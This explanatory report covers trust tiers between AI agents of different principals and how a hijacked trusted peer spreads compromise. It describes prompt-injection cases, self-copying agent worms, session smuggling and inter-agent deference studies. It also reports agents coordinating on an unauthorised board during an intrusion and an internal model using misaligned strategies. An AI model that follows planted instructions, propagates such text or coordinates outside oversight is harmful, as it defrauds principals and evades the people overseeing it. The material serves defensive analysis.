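# Trust tiers for AI agents and the danger of compromised trusted peers

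## Trust tiers, and what changes when a contact's agent is hijacked

An AI agent is a language model that plans and acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. It acts through tools such as a mailbox, a calendar, a shared folder or a bank account. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the basic mechanism as a loop in which the model plans a step, takes it, observes the outcome and plans again.

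AI agents increasingly exchange messages with other agents that act for different principals. Trade is the clearest example. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found agents negotiating with suppliers for Walmart, though humans still negotiated for the suppliers. In October, Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Startup Causa Prima raises $20 million to tackle billing disputes* on a company whose software lets buyers' and suppliers' agents work out payment terms with each other.

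A contact, which engineers also call a trusted peer, is another principal's agent with which one's own agent has an established relationship. A contact is not a principal, and its requests carry no authority of their own. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, likewise says that Claude need not follow the instructions of an agent that is negotiating for somebody else. An agent can act on a contact's request because its own principal has given permission beforehand. A trust tier is such a permission for a whole class of contacts, whose requests the agent may carry out up to a stated limit without asking its principal.

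*Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a working design published by Microsoft, gives each agent a named human sponsor and a trust score between 0 and 1,000. Below 400, an agent may only read, in a sealed-off environment. From 400 it gets standard tools within its assigned scope, from 700 it may coordinate with other agents, and from 900 it has full access and can change the rules. New agents start in the lowest tier and earn access to higher ones. An organisation can change all of these thresholds.

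The example used from here on is smaller and invented, and all its figures are assumptions. Ana runs a small business. Her agent deals with the agents of 20 contacts, each of which sends 50 requests a week. One contact is Ben, who has been her printer for three years. His bills average $400 and have never exceeded $2,000. Ben's agent may book work, open the files Ana shares with him and collect payment, all without her approval. Most of its requests concern dates, proofs and files; a few are bills.

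### Why not ask Ana every time?

If 20 contacts each send 50 requests a week, Ana receives 1,000. If she spent half a minute on each (another assumption), approving them would take more than eight hours a week. Her contacts would also have to wait for her approval. Grigera Naón cites a 2025 report by the research firm Ardent Partners in which invoices took more than eight days to process on average. Nearly half of the executives responsible for paying them named slow approval as their biggest challenge.

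The worse problem is that Ana would probably pay less attention as the requests piled up. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of a coding tool approve 97% of its requests for permission to act. That proves little, since most of the requests are for harmless commands, so Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was announcing an automated reviewer to replace the prompts, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake. But neither fact easily explains the decline over a session, and Ana would pass 50 requests early on Monday.

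Some users stop reading permission prompts altogether. In a survey of 16 agent users, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 chose "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away, while 3 read them carefully. That button in effect creates a trust tier that nobody designed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that such choices silently widen what the user trusts. A long run of approvals doesn't show that trust has grown, either, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes.

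There is a good case for setting the limits once, deliberately and in advance, but the evidence that this makes people safer is weaker than one might expect. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided on each action individually. Others first wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the people who wrote them blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach.

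The reason lies mostly in how people used the rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent the decision back to them. People approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, and the other 15 ran automatically. Yan's participants also faced only eighteen decisions, so they may never have reached the point where approval becomes a reflex, whereas Ana would be far past it. Still, the study is evidence against the hope that a tier is protective merely because the principal wrote it. Ana saves little effort if a tier refers most requests back to her, and if it refers none, its protection depends entirely on where its limits lie.

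### Four different failures

People who worry about tiers often speak of an "untrustworthy peer". The phrase covers four situations that call for different defences.

| Case | What is happening | Does an identity check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor | A stranger writes to Ana's agent under Ben's name | Yes, unless the stranger has stolen Ben's credentials |
| Dishonest principal | Ben pads his bills and his agent sends them on | No, the bills really do come from Ben |
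| Agent that errs | Ben's agent misreads an order and bills for 5,000 copies instead of 500 | No, the agent is genuine and mistaken |
| Hijacked contact | Ben is honest and the agent is his, but an attacker steers what it does | No, the identity and the credentials are both genuine |

An identity check typically relies on a digital signature. Ben's agent signs each message with a secret key, and Ana's agent uses the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way. This stops an impostor who doesn't have the secret key, but not one who has copied it. To Ana, that theft looks much like a hijacking.

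In a true hijacking, the attacker influences what Ben's agent decides to send, and the agent signs the message as it signs every other. The attacker doesn't need to copy anything, and the key stays on Ben's system. Ana's agent correctly finds that the signature is valid, but that doesn't help it detect the hijacking.

Ana's experience of Ben does help with the two middle cases. Three years of fair bills are decent evidence that he is honest and that his agent is competent. If he started padding his bills, she could dispute them or find another printer. It can be harder to say who is responsible for an error. In an example from Reid and colleagues, two organisations' agents exchange a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" but attach different meanings to it, so each side acts correctly according to its own understanding. But such mistakes tend to recur, and a record will show them.

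Ben's record is nearly worthless against a hijacking, because it holds no information about what his agent read this morning. It can even do harm, because the hijacked agent keeps the standing it had the day before, and the attacker can now use it. That makes Ben's agent a more valuable target the better he has behaved.

Ana can't look inside Ben's agent to find out, either. Reid and colleagues list this opacity among the main risks of dealing across organisations. Neither side can see the other's design, configuration or current state, and each side's logs and monitoring stop at its own boundary.

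### How a document can take over an agent

Attackers usually hijack an agent through prompt injection, which is text that the agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model receives the CV as material to assess but follows the hidden instruction, even though the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system. This indirect form of prompt injection is the one that matters for contacts.

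The weakness comes from how language models work. SQL injection, an older attack on databases, also hides commands in data, but programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark some passages as data and train a model to give them less weight, and Anthropic's constitution directs Claude to treat instructions inside documents as information. In David C's view, these measures impose a distinction that the technology itself lacks, and there may never be a complete fix.

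Models have become much harder to fool, though unevenly. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios, ten times each, against several coding agents in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models running with the automated reviewer. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with that product's own automatic review and 19.03% with full access and no review. The testers used fixed attacks tuned on an older Claude model, so an attacker who adapts to the target might do better. The spread between products matters more to Ana than the best score, because she can choose a resistant model for her own agent but not for Ben's.

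Suppose someone has planted text in a paper merchant's price list, and Ben's agent opens the list to compare prices, as Ben wants it to. Ben's agent then sends Ana's agent a bill for $1,900, payable to a new account. The sum is high for Ben but within what he has billed before. Ana's agent verifies the signature, finds that Ben's agent may collect payment without approval, and pays.

Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has legitimate authority, and someone who lacks that authority tricks the program into using it for them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a protected directory, so the company had given it permission to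 write there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy traced the problem to a compiler that "serves two masters". It drew authority from the company to write the statistics and from the user to write the debugging output, and it could not indicate which authority it was using at a given moment. Adding rules about file names did little to help, because there were other sensitive files to protect, each new restriction broke some legitimate program, and the conditions for opening a file eventually ran to fourteen logical operators. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write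 to it. A user without access to the billing file would then have had no capability for that file to give the compiler.

Ana's case involves two deputies. The attacker used Ben's agent to exploit Ana's trust in Ben, and Ana's agent to gain access to her bank account. If the planted text is passed along with the request, it may also steer Ana's agent and spread through it to her other contacts, which security engineers call lateral movement.

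Asking Ana to approve the payment might not have protected her. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself, and cites research in which people rarely noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them. Ana would have seen a printer she knows and a believable sum. Her only clue would have been the new account, if the prompt displayed it.

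David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing, a rule that came out of an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, Ben's agent could not have billed anyone while it was working on a stranger's price list. The rule is good for Ben, but Ana can't enforce it in his office, and applying it to her own agent protects her less than it seems to. When her agent reads a message from Ben's agent, its privileges drop to Ben's, which in his tier include getting paid. To be safe, they would have to drop to those of the least trusted person whose text shaped the message, and Ana doesn't know who that is.

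### Three questions about a request

The failure is easier to locate once three questions are kept apart.

**Who is asking?** Here it is Ben's agent, and a signature settles the matter. This question disposes of the ordinary impostor.

Ben's agent normally acts for Ben, but when it sent the bill it was acting for whoever doctored the price list. Reid and colleagues define authorisation as ensuring that each agent acts with a mandate from a principal. Ben's agent had no such mandate for this bill, although everything about the bill suggested it did. Tymshare's operating system failed in the same way. It checked that the compiler was allowed to write in the directory, but not on whose behalf it was writing.

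A policy check is a rule, enforced outside the model, that decides whether an action is allowed, no matter who asks for it or how trusted they are. For example, Ana might have a rule that no money goes to a new account until she has confirmed it with Ben by phone.

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested what happens when a system answers only the first question. They built a chain of four agents, replaced the one that reviews requests with a compromised version, and gave the attacker the secret signing key. With signatures as the only safeguard, the forged approvals led to unsafe actions just as they did with no safeguard. A separate check of each action against a policy stopped every unsafe action, even though the reviewer remained compromised. The trial was small, at 60 tasks per condition, and the researchers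 wrote the policy themselves. It shows that such a rule holds when an agent upstream has failed, but not whether Ana can write the right rules for her printer.

Proposals for technical standards are beginning to draw similar distinctions. King's (2026) draft framework for agents that deal with each other across organisations treats identity, authentication, authorisation and delegation as separate requirements. A request counts as verified only when the recipient has checked its sender, its authority and its permitted scope for that particular action. Ana's agent checked the sender of the $1,900 bill but inferred the authority and scope from Ben's tier.

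## Tracing how a compromise spreads between agents that trust each other

The attacker who doctored the price list didn't need to contact Ana, because the planted text reached Ben's agent, which sent her the bill. Ana can map where else such text might travel. She draws a dot for every agent, mailbox, folder and web page involved, and an arrow wherever text can pass from one to the next and end up in a model's input. She draws the arrow even if the text is only meant to be read as data. It helps to start from whatever she would least like to lose, such as the bank account, and trace the arrows backwards.

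Five kinds of path can connect Ben's agent to hers.

| Path | How planted text could reach Ana's agent | Closest counterpart in an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | It arrives inside a bill or a question from Ben's agent | A worm that mails itself to an address book |
| Shared files and memory | Ana's agent opens a proof in the shared folder, or recalls a note it once made from one | An infected document on a shared drive |
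| Delegated tasks | Ana's agent takes over an order that Ben's agent has half finished | A server that accepts jobs from another machine |
| Agent descriptions | Ana's agent reads the page on which Ben's agent lists its skills | A tampered update from a known software supplier |
| Remembered sessions | Ben's agent adds to a conversation that Ana's agent still has on record | A stolen login session that is still open |

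Descriptions are easy to overlook because an agent reads them before any request arrives. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for connecting agents from different makers, each agent publishes an "AgentCard" that lists what it can do. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that a card can contain an injection, and that an agent with a good history can change its card later. If Ana last checked Ben's card three years ago, Ana would have missed any change since then.

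Some paths between agents exist although nobody planned them. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents, in which separate runs were supposed to be isolated from each other. In one set-up, they started two containers (sealed-off software environments) with the default network settings, placed three new markers in the first and read all three from the second. Switching off the second container's network stopped the transfer. No model took part, so the test shows that a path was open, but not that an agent would have found it. In Ana's case, such a path might be a calendar that both agents can edit, or a folder left over from a finished job.

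Ana should note next to each arrow which tools her agent can use while reading the text, and whether the text will be stored. A doctored proof does little harm if her agent can only view it, but it is dangerous if the agent can also make payments or if it saves a summary that it will consult next month.

Her map will be incomplete because she can't see who her contacts are connected to. Assuming each of her 20 contacts also has 20 contacts, up to 380 agents are missing from it. The map should show this with a dot marked "unknown" behind every contact, including Ben.

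### What changes when the carrier is language

In an ordinary network, an attacker who controls one computer moves to the next by exploiting a software flaw, stealing a password or abusing a connection the second computer accepts. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue that prompt injection has grown into a comparable kind of malware, which they call promptware. They divide an attack into seven stages. The attacker gets text into a model's context, gets the model past its safety training, explores what the application can reach, makes the text persist, sets up remote control, moves to other systems and does the damage. Attackers may skip or combine stages.

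Lateral movement is easier in one respect when the attack is written in language, because the attacker doesn't have to break into the next system. Promptware travels through the channels that agents already use for their work, such as shared data and outgoing messages. A security tool that looks for break-ins has little to detect, since Ben's agent is supposed to write to Ana's.

Planted text is a less reliable way to spread a compromise than a conventional exploit, which generally behaves the same way each time it runs against the same software. The text may steer a model on one occasion and fail on the next, so the attack can fail at any link in a chain of agents. An attacker can try repeatedly, though, and can easily reword a message that failed. The text may also change as it spreads, because models paraphrase what they pass on.

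Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 prominent studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Lateral movement appeared in none of the 3 from 2023, 3 of the 12 from 2024 and 8 of the 21 since then. No attack covered more than five of the seven stages. The trend is suggestive, but many of the 36 are demonstrations by researchers, and at least one is a simulation. The counts therefore show that people have learned to make promptware spread, but they are a poor guide to how often criminals do it.

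### Experiments on spread

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) reported an early simulation of this spread, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. One agent read an outside document and passed its work down a chain of agents that summarised, edited and wrote. Lee and Tiwari planted text in the documents for 120 user requests, and some of that text included an instruction to copy it onward. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, text without the instruction rarely got past the second agent, while self-copying text could reach the end of the chain.

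GPT-4o, the stronger model, ignored 66% of the self-copying attacks, while GPT-3.5 ignored only 9%. But when an attack did work on GPT-4o, it copied the text more faithfully and carried out the harmful task more accurately than GPT-3.5. Lee and Tiwari also tried labelling each message with the name of the agent that sent it. The label alone reduced the attacks' success by only 5%, but combined with a second kind of marking, it stopped all of them. Knowing that a message comes from Ben's agent would therefore do little on its own to keep Ana's agent from following it.

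The same study simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, with one agent infected at the start. All the agents carried the text by turn 4.7 in the town of 10 and by turn 6.3 in the town of 20. The number of carriers grew almost exponentially at first, then levelled off as uninfected agents ran out, following the S-shaped curve of logistic growth.

Whether this happened depended on the agents' memory. Each agent recalled three memories at a time, chosen partly by an importance score that a model assigned from 1 to 10. The planted text scored 1.94 on average, and the outbreak died out after three turns. A version that also manipulated the scoring scored 10 and spread throughout the town. A contact's agent is therefore much less dangerous if it forgets the harmful text it reads than if it stores that text as important.

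Lee and Tiwari's attacks were fixed pieces of text, but a hijacked peer can also hold a conversation and adapt to the replies. Unit 42 demonstrated this over a working A2A connection in October 2025. It set up a financial assistant that requested market news from a research assistant under the team's control. In one demonstration, the research assistant asked a series of innocent-looking questions before it delivered the news. The financial assistant's answers revealed its instructions, list of tools and earlier conversation with the user. In the other demonstration, the research assistant slipped in extra requests, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not ordered.

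A user of an ordinary chat product would probably have seen only the news summary. Unit 42 named the method agent session smuggling and found no flaw in A2A, since the method can work over any connection that keeps track of earlier turns. Two staged demonstrations can't show how often it would succeed, and Unit 42 had not seen it used in real attacks. But they do show a gap that Ana might miss in her tiers, because her limits govern what Ben's agent may ask for, while this attack would arrive in its answer to a question from her own agent.

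#### A worm on real agent software

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (*AgentWorm*, 2026) tested a self-copying attack on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents that had more than 40,000 active installations. They ran the program unmodified on an isolated network, where the agents could reach each other only through a simulated chat channel. A trial counted as a success if the worm got into the file of standing instructions that the victim loads at every start, ran its commands after a restart, and passed itself on when the victim replied to a harmless message.

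The worm succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. Its success rate ranged from 40% against Kimi-K2.5 to 84% against Minimax-M2.5. The rate also varied by route: 82% for add-on packages that an infected agent recommended, 55% for direct messages and 51% for links to web pages. The trials used five models from early 2026, and the Claude results described earlier suggest that the most resistant models would be infected less often. Ana doesn't know which model Ben uses, so she can't tell which rate applies.

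A model that refused the worm once could still be compromised on a later attempt. Allowing up to three attempts on each victim raised the worm's success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached about 90%, so the model's refusals were partly consistent but not reliable. GLM-5 resisted repeated attempts better, and the worm's success rate against it rose only from 48% to 56%.

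Zhang and colleagues restarted 90 infected agents five times each. At the end, all 90 still had the worm's text in their instructions, and none had removed it unprompted.

They also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops. Chains lasted 4.8 hops on average when they used add-on packages and 4.1 when they used web links, because a fixed file or page carried the text and every victim received an exact copy. Chains that used direct messages lasted only 3.0 hops, because each model reworded the text a little and what began as an order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a peer. On Ana's map, then, an arrow that runs through a shared file deserves at least as much suspicion as one that runs through a message.

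Infected agents can be hard to recognise. When Zhang and colleagues blocked agents from running unapproved system commands, the worm's commands failed every time. Yet it still established itself in 75% of trials and passed itself on in 70%, almost as often as without the block. They call these agents asymptomatic carriers. Ben's agent could behave normally in his office and still infect his customers' agents.

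Running all tools in a sandbox, a disposable environment whose changes are discarded when the session ends, stopped the worm because nothing it wrote reached the real instruction file. The researchers then looked at 50 public configuration files from current or former OpenClaw users. None had the sandbox switched on. Of the 36 files that were backups, 29 required callers to authenticate, but authentication doesn't stop a worm that arrives in an authenticated conversation.

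An adapted version of the attack also worked on Hermes Agent, which a different team built and which scans add-ons before installing them. It succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% on OpenClaw. Zhang and colleagues expect the attack to spread more slowly outside the laboratory, where channels are full of people and other traffic and someone may notice an odd request to change a configuration file.

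### Real products and real attacks

The evidence from outside research networks is patchier, and some of the best-known cases show less than their headlines suggest.

ServiceNow, a platform companies use for support tickets and other internal work, offers a set of agents called Now Assist. The Hacker News reported in November 2025 that AppOmni, a security company, had found that one of these agents could draw a more powerful one into an attack. The finding came from a researcher's test, in which no customer lost data.

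In one test, Aaron Costello set up an agent that could read and categorise tickets and another that could also change records. Using an account with few rights, he filed a ticket with a task planted in its description. An administrator then had the first agent process the ticket. That agent couldn't do the planted task, so the platform brought in the second one, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into Costello's own. Both agents ran with the administrator's rights. In other tests, Costello got an agent to make an attacker's account an administrator.

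ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the attack. The attack depended on default settings that put agents serving the same channel in the same team and let them find and call each other. ServiceNow confirmed that it had intended this behaviour and clarified its documentation. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such attacks, so it had a reason to publicise the problem, but the two companies agreed about what the software did.

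This is another confused deputy problem, with an extra step. Nobody decided that the ticket reader should have access to the record editor. The platform granted team membership automatically, and that membership worked as a trust tier. Someone who maps only the links between companies would miss this one. If Ana has more than one agent, she should also map the links between them, since an agent with no access to her bank account may be able to send requests to one that has it.

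#### Attempts in the wild

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply, gave researchers their first large set of examples of agents publicly trying to manipulate other agents. Simula Research Laboratory's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026) counted 506 injection attacks among 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from three days in January, about one for every 45 items.

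Other counts differ widely because they measure different things. *When Agents Talk* (2026), which covers 17 days, classed 18.28% of 228,684 posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious, a category far broader than injections. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that over nine days, social engineering made up 31.9% of attacks and prompt injection only 3.7%. Attackers on Moltbook evidently relied more on ordinary persuasion than on hidden commands, and a filter that looks for hidden commands would miss most of that persuasion.

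These are all counts of attempts. An experiment by the security firm Zenity Labs provides evidence that posts changed what agents did. The Decoder reports that its researchers published posts linking to their own site, and more than 1,000 distinct agent endpoints visited it within a week. The researchers deliberately stopped there. Following a link is a much smaller step than handing over money, but the web route in the AgentWorm tests had to start with it.

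Moltbook is also an imperfect guide to Ana's situation. Most agents there meet as strangers. According to Michael Riegler, quoted in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, people had instructed the most prolific manipulators to behave as they did. Those agents therefore had dishonest principals, unlike a hijacked contact, whose principal is honest.

The largest loss involving a trusted AI tool is the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, traces it to June, when an engineer downloaded malicious software while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned a lot about the engineer's team. They later used fake job interviews to reach staff. EconoTimes' *Binance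 Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that the company's internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of the engineers who worked on its wallets.

That is lateral movement through an AI tool that employees had reason to trust, but it may not be a case of one agent infecting another. Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among several techniques, which could mean that the attackers steered the tool with planted text or that they operated it from a machine they controlled. Binance blames North Korea, which denies responsibility.

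Agents have also spread harmful conduct among themselves without any outside attacker. Wu and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board while breaking into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood, two AI safety organisations, found about 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and concluded that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI attributed the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that used misaligned strategies to solve difficult tasks. How the agents first came together on the board remains unclear. They may have used a hidden channel, had the same inputs, or found the board independently. The case shows why the map should include shared places where agents can write.

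### When one infection becomes many

Whether a hijack stays with one agent or spreads through a network depends largely on how many trusted contacts an infected agent reaches (k) and the probability that it infects any one of them (q). An infected agent infects kq others on average, those infect (kq)² in the next round, and so on.

If kq is below 1, each round is smaller than the one before, and the total number of infected agents, including the first, averages 1/(1 − kq). If kq is above 1, the rounds grow until there are no new agents left to infect.

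Suppose every agent has 20 contacts, as Ana's does, and reaches all of them. The threshold is then q = 5%. With q at 2%, kq is 0.4 and a hijack ends with 1.7 infected agents on average. With q at 4%, the average is 5. With q at 10%, kq is 2 and the expected total reaches 63 after five rounds. If agents had only 5 contacts, q would have to exceed 20% before an outbreak could sustain itself. Removing arrows from the map therefore works just as well in this model as making agents harder to fool.

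Wu and colleagues account for time by replacing k with the number of handoffs an infected agent makes before it recovers or somebody isolates it. An agent that passes text to 4 contacts a day and stays infected for five days makes 20 handoffs. If its owner catches the problem after one day, it makes 4. With q at 10%, that lowers the average number of agents it infects from 2 to 0.4, and the outbreak dies out. All of these figures are assumptions.

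Nobody has a good estimate of q for real contacts. Wu and colleagues came closest with an experiment on a single handoff. They used a model with weakened safeguards to write the openings of 20 tasks, each leading up to a forbidden action. A second agent then took over the unfinished task, and its only new instruction was "Continue". Across four model set-ups, the second agent carried out the forbidden action in 40–95% of cases, compared with 0–5% on normal tasks.

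The risk of harm also depended on how much of the task the agent inherited. deepseek-v4-flash did nothing harmful when the history stopped 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through, though it often stalled instead of finding a safe way to finish. When it received the complete history, which included a forbidden action ready to be carried out, it did harm in 85% of cases. An almost finished task from a contact may therefore be riskier to accept than a vague suggestion.

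Those rates are not values of q, because the second agent never had to pass anything on. If they were, three handoffs per agent would be enough for an outbreak. The unsafe steps also appeared as the agent's own earlier work, not as a message from a contact, and each model tried each scenario only once. Wu and colleagues warn against inferring a spread rate from the results.

The projections in *AgentWorm* need similar care because they depend heavily on an assumed rate of five contacts per round. Zhang and colleagues multiplied that rate by their laboratory success rates to get between 2.0 and 4.2 new infections per agent, depending on the model. For a population of 40,000, they project that 95–97% of agents would end up infected if owners cleaned 5% of the infected ones each round, and 37–58% if owners cleaned half.

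The simple model also leaves out the structure of the network. An agent infected by one of its 20 contacts has only 19 left to infect, and in a close circle of businesses many of those will already be infected, which slows the spread. An outbreak can speed up when some agents have far more contacts than others. An accountant's agent with 500 clients can keep an outbreak going even where the average business has few contacts.

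Wu and colleagues account for differences between models with a table showing, for each type of agent, how many agents of every type one infected agent goes on to infect. The threshold for spread then depends on the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how fast infections multiply across the whole system, rather than on a simple average.

The links aren't independent either. If many contacts run the same model, text that fools one is likely to fool the others. Luck also matters while few agents are infected. If each agent has 20 links and a 10% chance of infecting the contact on each one, an outbreak from a single agent still has about an 18% chance of dying out, although kq is 2.

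The threshold also doesn't measure how often outbreaks begin. If an agent goes astray by itself with probability p at each decision, the chance that this happens at least once in M independent decisions is 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ. Ana's contacts send 52,000 requests a year. Assuming each request involves one decision and p is 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one such event in a year would be about 41%.

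kq measures spread, not damage. Ana could lose $1,900 in a network where kq is close to zero, because a fraudulent bill has to cross only one link and doesn't have to infect her agent.

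## Measuring how much more a model concedes to a trusted agent

Ana's tier sets what Ben's agent may have without her approval, but it doesn't fully determine what her own agent will give him. A language model interprets each message, and it may be more willing to comply with another agent than with a stranger, whatever the tier allows. Any such deference adds to the access the tier already grants. It matters most where no policy check limits the model, for example when Ben's agent asks for a file that Ana never thought to forbid.

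One measure of deference is the rate at which a model carries out a request from a trusted agent minus the rate at which it carries out the same request from another source. If Ana's agent obeyed a harmful request from Ben's agent 30% of the time and the same request on a web page 10% of the time (both invented figures), the difference would be 20 percentage points. This is hard to measure because everything except the source has to stay the same.

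### One malicious command, three routes

In a widely quoted measurement, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (*The Dark Side of LLMs*, 2025) tried three ways to make agents install a program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. On the direct route, they put the command in the user's message. On the document route, they hid it in a file that the agent consulted while answering an innocent question. On the peer route, one agent read such a file and passed the command to a second agent, which could run commands on the machine.

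Of 18 models, 17 (94.4%) ran the program when the command came directly, 15 (83.3%) when it came through a document, and all 18 when it came from another agent. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models judge instructions by their source rather than their content, and that models that refuse a direct command will run the same command when a peer agent sends it.

An earlier version of the paper reported very different figures for 17 models: 41.2% for the direct route, 52.9% for documents and 82.4% for peers. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) still quotes the older figures.

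The most likely reason for the change is that the researchers made more attempts. The earlier version describes a single malicious command. The current one combines two messages with three forms of the command, for six prompts, and counts a model as vulnerable if any of them worked. This can raise the rate a lot. If each prompt had a 40% chance of success and the outcomes were independent, at least one of the six would succeed 95% of the time. The one additional model can't explain much of the difference.

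The new counting method also undermines the comparison between routes. The direct route was the least effective under the old method, but it is now more effective than the document route. The peer route is still the most effective, but it worked on only one more model than the direct route, and only 3 of the 18 models resisted another route and then gave way to a peer.

Results for single prompts are more informative. The prompt that worked best on the peer route succeeded against all 18 models there. Its success rate across all three routes was 85.2%, which implies about 78% on the other two and a gap of 22 points, though this prompt was chosen for its success with peers. *AgentLeak* (2026), which measures privacy leaks in systems of cooperating agents, found a smaller gap. Attacks through coordination between agents succeeded 82.9% of the time, compared with 79.8% for attacks through prompts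 and 78.9% for attacks through tools. Defences on every route may be too weak for such tests to show much difference.

### Deference, or a job description?

Even a clear gap wouldn't prove that the models trusted their peers, because the source wasn't the only thing that differed. Lupinacci and colleagues gave each model only a few sentences of standing instructions, telling it to work "efficiently and securely". On the peer route, they also told the model that other agents would invoke it to complete operations, so following those agents' requests was its job.

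In the earlier version, the researchers also asked the model on the direct route to assess whether the text was malicious and to run the command only if it seemed safe. The instructions they published for the peer route contain no such request. This difference alone could have made models more careful with the direct command.

Some of the results contradict the general claim. In the earlier version, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B ran the command when it came from a document but refused it when it came from a peer. That version also lists Llama 3 8B inconsistently, as both running the program on the direct route and resisting it.

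The study is good evidence that many mid-2025 models would run a dangerous command if someone tried a few wordings, but weak evidence that they did so because of a peer's standing. The results still give Ana reason not to tell her agent that it exists to serve her contacts' agents, because that would recreate the conditions of the peer route.

### What newer models do

Crude commands work less well on newer models than on the ones in that study. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, with 50 prompts designed to make them call a tool when their policy forbade it. Twelve models never made the call in 500 trials each, and two made it in 2.0% of trials or fewer. GPT-4.1-mini made it in 24.0% of trials, with rates for individual prompts ranging from 0 to 100%.

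One of the two was GPT-4o-mini, which had given way on all three routes in Lupinacci and colleagues' earlier version. So a model's resistance depends on the wording, the standing instructions and whether the text arrives as a user's message or as a tool's output.

An attacker who controls Ben's agent is unlikely to send a crude command. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested agents on simulated office work. In legal tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted most planted instructions that were overtly harmful, but far fewer that looked like ordinary steps in the work. Models treated a fake "partner directive" in a case file the same as a genuine one. In finance tasks, where attackers could only plant text in web pages, they succeeded 18% of the time, less than a third as often as in legal tasks. A bill from Ben's agent is more like the directive than the web page, because Ana's agent is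 supposed to act on bills.

In 77.0% of 200 tasks with planted instructions, Opus 4.6 finished its assigned work and neither followed nor mentioned the instruction. That is good for the task, but Ana wouldn't learn that Ben's agent had sent her something malicious.

#### The effect of a label

Researchers can test the effect of standing more directly by changing who an agent appears to be. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had a lead agent divide work among four assistants, one of which had a private, risky goal. The researchers could falsify the labels that described the assistants to the lead agent. They collected 27,826 valid runs with eight lead models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

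The lead agent obtained the risky assistant's answer in 25.9% of tasks when the labels correctly showed which assistants came from its own model family, and in 74.6% when the researchers reversed the labels. Reversing them had a much smaller effect on actions, raising the share of tasks in which the risky answer determined what was done from 18.1% to 25.3%. Some of the increase may not be due to the labels, because the models behind them also change in the examples that Mao and colleagues print. But *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) similarly found that invented agreement among peers can steer a model's answers, and that the strength of this effect depends on who the peers appear to be.

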